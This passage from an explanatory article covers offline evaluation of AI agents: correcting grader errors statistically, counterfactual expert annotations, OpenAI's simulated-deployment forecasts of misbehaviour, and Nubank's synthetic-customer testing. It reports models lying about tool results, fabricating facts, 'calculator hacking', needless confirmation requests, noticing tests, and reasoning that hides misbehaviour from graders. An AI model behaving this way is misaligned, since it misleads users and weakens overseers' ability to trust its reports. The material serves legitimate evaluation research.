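Suppose the grader passes 132 of the 300 withheld drafts, or 44%. The evaluator picks 50 of the 300 at random and has analysts check them carefully without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader passed 22 of the 50, but the analysts find that only 20 of the 50 are correct. The grader's pass rate on the sample is therefore 4 percentage points too high (2/50), so the evaluator lowers the shadow success rate from 44% to 40%.

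Let fᵢ be the grader's verdict on draft i (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and Yᵢ the analysts' verdict. With N drafts in total and n audited, the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of fᵢ over all drafts + (1/n) × the sum of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the audited drafts.

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. It is the doubly robust formula with the grader's verdict as the prediction and the audit rate, here 50/300, as the chance of seeing the true score. Because the evaluator sets that rate, it can't be wrong, and even a terrible grader doesn't bias the result. If she audits some kinds of draft more often than others, she has to divide each difference by the audit rate for that kind of draft.

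A bad grader makes the result less precise, because the uncertainty depends on how much Yᵢ − fᵢ varies from draft to draft. If the grader wrongly passed three of the 50 audited drafts and wrongly failed one, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the true rate would probably be between 33% and 47%. The 50 human verdicts alone would leave a margin of about 12 points.

If the grader is poor enough, the estimate is more precise without its verdicts. If the retailer's grader erred as often as Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge, which passed failures nearly as often as successes, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 13 points, slightly wider than the margin from the 50 human verdicts alone. A refinement of the method multiplies the grader's verdicts by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, so that an uninformative grader has less influence.

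Fifty audits may not settle the retailer's decision. At a success rate of 33%, the gate is worth keeping if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right one does good. At 47%, the harm must be more than about 0.9 times the good. A retailer with c/v = 0.8 would therefore keep the gate at 33% but not at 47%. Auditing 200 drafts would reduce the margin to a little over 2 points, partly because only 100 drafts would remain unchecked.

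The evaluator could also reuse error rates from an earlier audit of executed drafts. If the grader passes 95% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, the error-rate formula gives (0.44 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), which is also 40%. But this works only if those rates also hold for the withheld drafts, which can't be checked by auditing only executed drafts.

### Asking experts about drafts nobody can run

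If a draft from months ago would have called an outside service, there may be no result to grade. The evaluator can give the draft a range of scores from the worst case to the best, or ask an expert what would probably have happened. Tang and Wiens call the expert's answer a *counterfactual annotation* and study how to combine it with real data.

Simply adding the annotations to the log as new cases is a mistake, even if they are perfect. In one example, two kinds of case are equally common. One always succeeds and the other always fails, so the true success rate is 50%. The log contains one case of each kind. An expert annotates the successful case, correctly saying that a different action would also have succeeded. If the evaluator enters this annotation as a new case, the measured success rate rises to two in three, or 67%, because the successful case is counted twice.

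Tang and Wiens instead divide each case's weight between what happened and what an expert says would have happened, so that every case still counts once. If an expert has annotated every alternative, the weights can be equal. A new policy's value in each case is then the average of the observed and annotated results, weighted by the probability that the policy would take each action.

They tested this on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They generated 50 sets of 1,000 patient histories and estimated how well other treatment policies would have done. The simulator supplied the annotations, so no doctors took part.

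| Method | Typical error | Agreement with the true ranking of policies (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Perfect annotations, added as new cases | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Perfect annotations, reweighted | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Biased annotations, reweighted | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Biased annotations, corrected and reweighted | 0.028 | 0.98 |

Perfect annotations were worse than none when they were added carelessly. The biased annotations assumed that the old policy would continue after the patient received a different treatment. Doctors would probably make this mistake because they know the old policy, but they should predict what would happen if the new policy took over after that treatment. Tang and Wiens corrected for this by using the logged histories to estimate how much the two policies' later results would differ, then subtracting that difference from each annotation.

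An expert's bias matters less when the log contains many real examples of the same action, because they dilute the error. A gate with a fixed threshold leaves no live examples of the drafts it withholds, so the expert's bias directly affects the estimate. Suppose the retailer has 300 withheld drafts and has graded 200 of them, finding 100 correct. If 20 of the 100 ungraded drafts are correct but an analyst expects 30, the estimated success rate is 130/300, or 43%, instead of 40%.

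The evaluator can check whether the analyst is too optimistic by mixing in drafts whose results she knows. If the analyst predicts 50% success on those drafts and only 40% were correct, the evaluator can lower the other predictions by 10 percentage points, as in a grader audit. This correction assumes that the analyst is equally optimistic about both sets of drafts, which is hard to confirm when nobody can run the drafts in one set.

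## How well have shadow results predicted live ones?

The most direct test of a shadow estimate is to wait for the live result and compare the two. OpenAI has done this for new ChatGPT models, and the digital bank Nubank has done something similar for its customer-service agents. Both companies were testing methods they use themselves.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave and later counted how often it did. The 20 categories they tracked included disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. They measured failures per 100,000 replies rather than success rates, so the results don't show how accurately a shadow run would measure the retailer's 40%. OpenAI also made the models and the graders, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private.

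### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers pick random user messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to each, given the conversation up to that point (the *prefix*).

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list. The researchers add any it finds, then freeze the grader prompts. The forecast is the share of replies that the graders flag. After the release, the same graders score GPT-5.4's real conversations.

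The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues forecast rates for the last three releases, which gives 60 pairs of forecast and live rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Direction of change

OpenAI already compared models before release using a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It publishes each new model's results in a *system card*, the safety report that accompanies a release. The prompts cover nine of the 20 categories.

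Among those nine, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on those prompts. Excluding the ties, the prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 10 cases.

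The other 14 cases had smaller changes. Simulation got 8 of those right and the challenging prompts got 9, which is close to chance. A company reading a forecast before release doesn't know which changes will be large, so it can't assume any particular prediction is 92% reliable.

### Size of the rates

The 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a log scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for rare and common misbehaviour. But some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will have a high correlation. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. Both were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

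The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
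| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered a formal test that scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. Simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). A few categories dominated the average. Simulation's advantage on lying about tools was almost exactly as large as its disadvantage on fabricated facts, and it also did much worse on calculator hacking.

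Simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of this pattern is built into the comparison. Using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change, so its error is largest in the categories that changed most.

Even so, a forecast that assumes no change can never predict one. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would roughly triple. That is useful to know before a release, even if the old rates would have been as accurate on average.

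The challenging prompts predicted live rates less accurately than simulation, which scored better in 6 of the 9 categories. These prompts provoke misbehaviour far more often than ordinary use does, so Williams and colleagues had to convert the results into live rates, using a line fitted to three earlier models for each category. For help with non-violent crime, this method forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000, simulation forecast 12.0, and the live rate was 11.4.

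### What OpenAI knew before the release

Williams and colleagues registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts used in these comparisons on 20 April 2026, after the live measurement period had ended. They had registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, but then made the simulation more realistic and produced new ones. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two errors. One had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. The other was a typing mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rates look like a poor forecast. Correcting both errors weakened the case for simulation. The table gives the p-value at each stage for the claim that simulation forecasts better, where a smaller value means stronger evidence.

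| Stage | Against previous rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release (6 March) | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| After release, results unseen (20 April) | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, results seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Keeping the results hidden prevented the team from adjusting the April forecasts to fit them. But only the first row shows what the method could do before a release, and there it didn't clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the results.

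### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live conversations. This splits the error in two:

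forecast / live rate = (GPT-5.4 on old prefixes / GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes) × (GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes / live rate).

The first ratio measures the effect of using conversations from the previous model's users. The second measures how much the replay differs from the live system, which corresponds to the state error in the retailer's example. The two effects can partly cancel each other out, as the retailer's errors could.

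The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main problem was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live system's, and say they have since fixed this. However, they got the 2.5-fold estimate by removing a known error from old forecasts, and new forecasts could go wrong in other ways.

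Changes in what users ask may be harder to fix. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation didn't necessarily come from users. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from long periods, and now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

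Each simulation also stops after one reply. If a new model makes users bolder or more suspicious, the old prefixes won't reflect that change. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast can cover only the categories on the list, so the process includes an audit. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that model's release. This was an easy test because, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

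The audit of live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. They had only one real example to check that assumption against.

Detecting rarer failures requires other methods. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

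### Imitating the tools

The replay problem gets worse when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and an unreleased model can't safely do that on live systems. So Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' outputs. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, using only tasks for which they still had all the code.

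They gave the imitating model four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical call gets an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their replies
- read-only access to network services.

A third model then judged which of two runs was real and which was simulated. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

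This tests whether the replies look real, but a reply can look real and still be wrong. GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and judged the runs, so it could have overlooked mistakes it tends to make itself.

Williams and colleagues had better evidence for their own purpose. When they reran GPT-5.4 on its old tasks with imitated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real runs. But the original record was available for every one of these tasks, and such a record helps less when a new model takes a different route.

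### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To check for this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and decide whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests. Many of the conventional tests had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions.

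They also checked the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, or thinking about how someone will grade or supervise its work. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of conversations from conventional tests, depending on the test. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations, but an unreleased model continues conversations that another model began, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Broken tools could also reveal that it is being tested. A commenter on a forum post about Williams and colleagues' study said that models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, but that this seems to happen in real use too.

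### Using public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

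Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and some of the graders rely on it. When the graders didn't have the reasoning, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat on five OpenAI models. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, than in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges with no tools, so an auditor evaluating a database agent would probably need records of people using one.

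### Later releases

The full method includes checking each forecast after the release, but OpenAI couldn't do this fairly for GPT-5.5. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation had changed so much since the GPT-5.5 forecasts that a fair comparison with live rates was no longer feasible. A company that keeps improving its simulation should therefore keep a working copy of the old version until the live results arrive.

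The replay appears to have improved. When OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the simulated rates typically differed from the live ones by a factor of 1.2. This tests the replay but not the forecast for a new model, which also depends on how users' requests change.

The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, compared a simulation of Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so if the replay halved both models' rates, their ratio would still be right. The simulations predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and that nothing else would change significantly. OpenAI used a lenient test in which one comparison in ten would look significant by chance if nothing had changed.

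OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, some of the difference may be due to Astra's misbehaviour being harder to detect.

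### Ranking customer-service agents

Nubank wanted to choose between versions of an agent, so ranking them correctly mattered more than estimating their rates accurately. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank has AI-generated customers talk to each version while another program simulates the tools' replies. The simulator, Snowglobe, generates every conversation from the first message instead of continuing real ones.

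Alcobaça and colleagues checked it on four versions of a card-delivery agent, all of which had already served real customers. For each version, the same model judge graded 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones on five criteria. The table gives the average failure rate. The last column comes from a simpler simulator that had the same background information but less detailed planning.

| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
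|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 36% | 34% | 38% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 46% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, so a company can't assume that all synthetic customers give reliable rankings.

The correlation between Snowglobe's failure rates and the real ones was 0.74, but it was based on only four versions. A random ordering of four versions would match the real ranking at least this well one time in six. The synthetic customers also wrote much more than real ones, typically 111 words over six messages compared with 19 words over three. Nubank's experts correctly labelled 77 of 100 conversations as real or simulated.

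Nubank then used the simulator to develop a broader agent for managing cards. In simulation, the chosen version transferred customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, down from 22.4% for the first version. In a live A/B test, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a human was 4.9 points higher with the new agent than with the old card-delivery agent. Because the live test didn't include the first version of the new agent, it can't show whether the simulated improvement of 6.4 points was accurate.

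Later, Alcobaça and colleagues simulated more than 16,000 conversations to compare 29 set-ups of the card-management agent, most of them using models anyone can download. The set-up they chose left fewer conversations incomplete than the existing agent (22.6% against 37.6%) but failed far more often to retrieve the information it needed (35.2% against 2.4%). They improved its prompt to reduce those failures, then tested it live. Customers solved their problems without asking for a human 8.8 percentage points more often, and satisfaction didn't change significantly.

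The simulation helped Nubank find an agent worth testing, but the live results cover only the set-up Nubank chose. Some of the others might have done better with real customers, but they have no live results because, like the retailer's withheld drafts, they never reached customers.

Neither company compared shadow and live grades request by request. Williams and colleagues published only overall rates, and Nubank's simulated customers had no real counterparts. Both studies also used traffic that had reached users, so neither tested whether shadow runs work as well on drafts that a gate had flagged as likely to fail.
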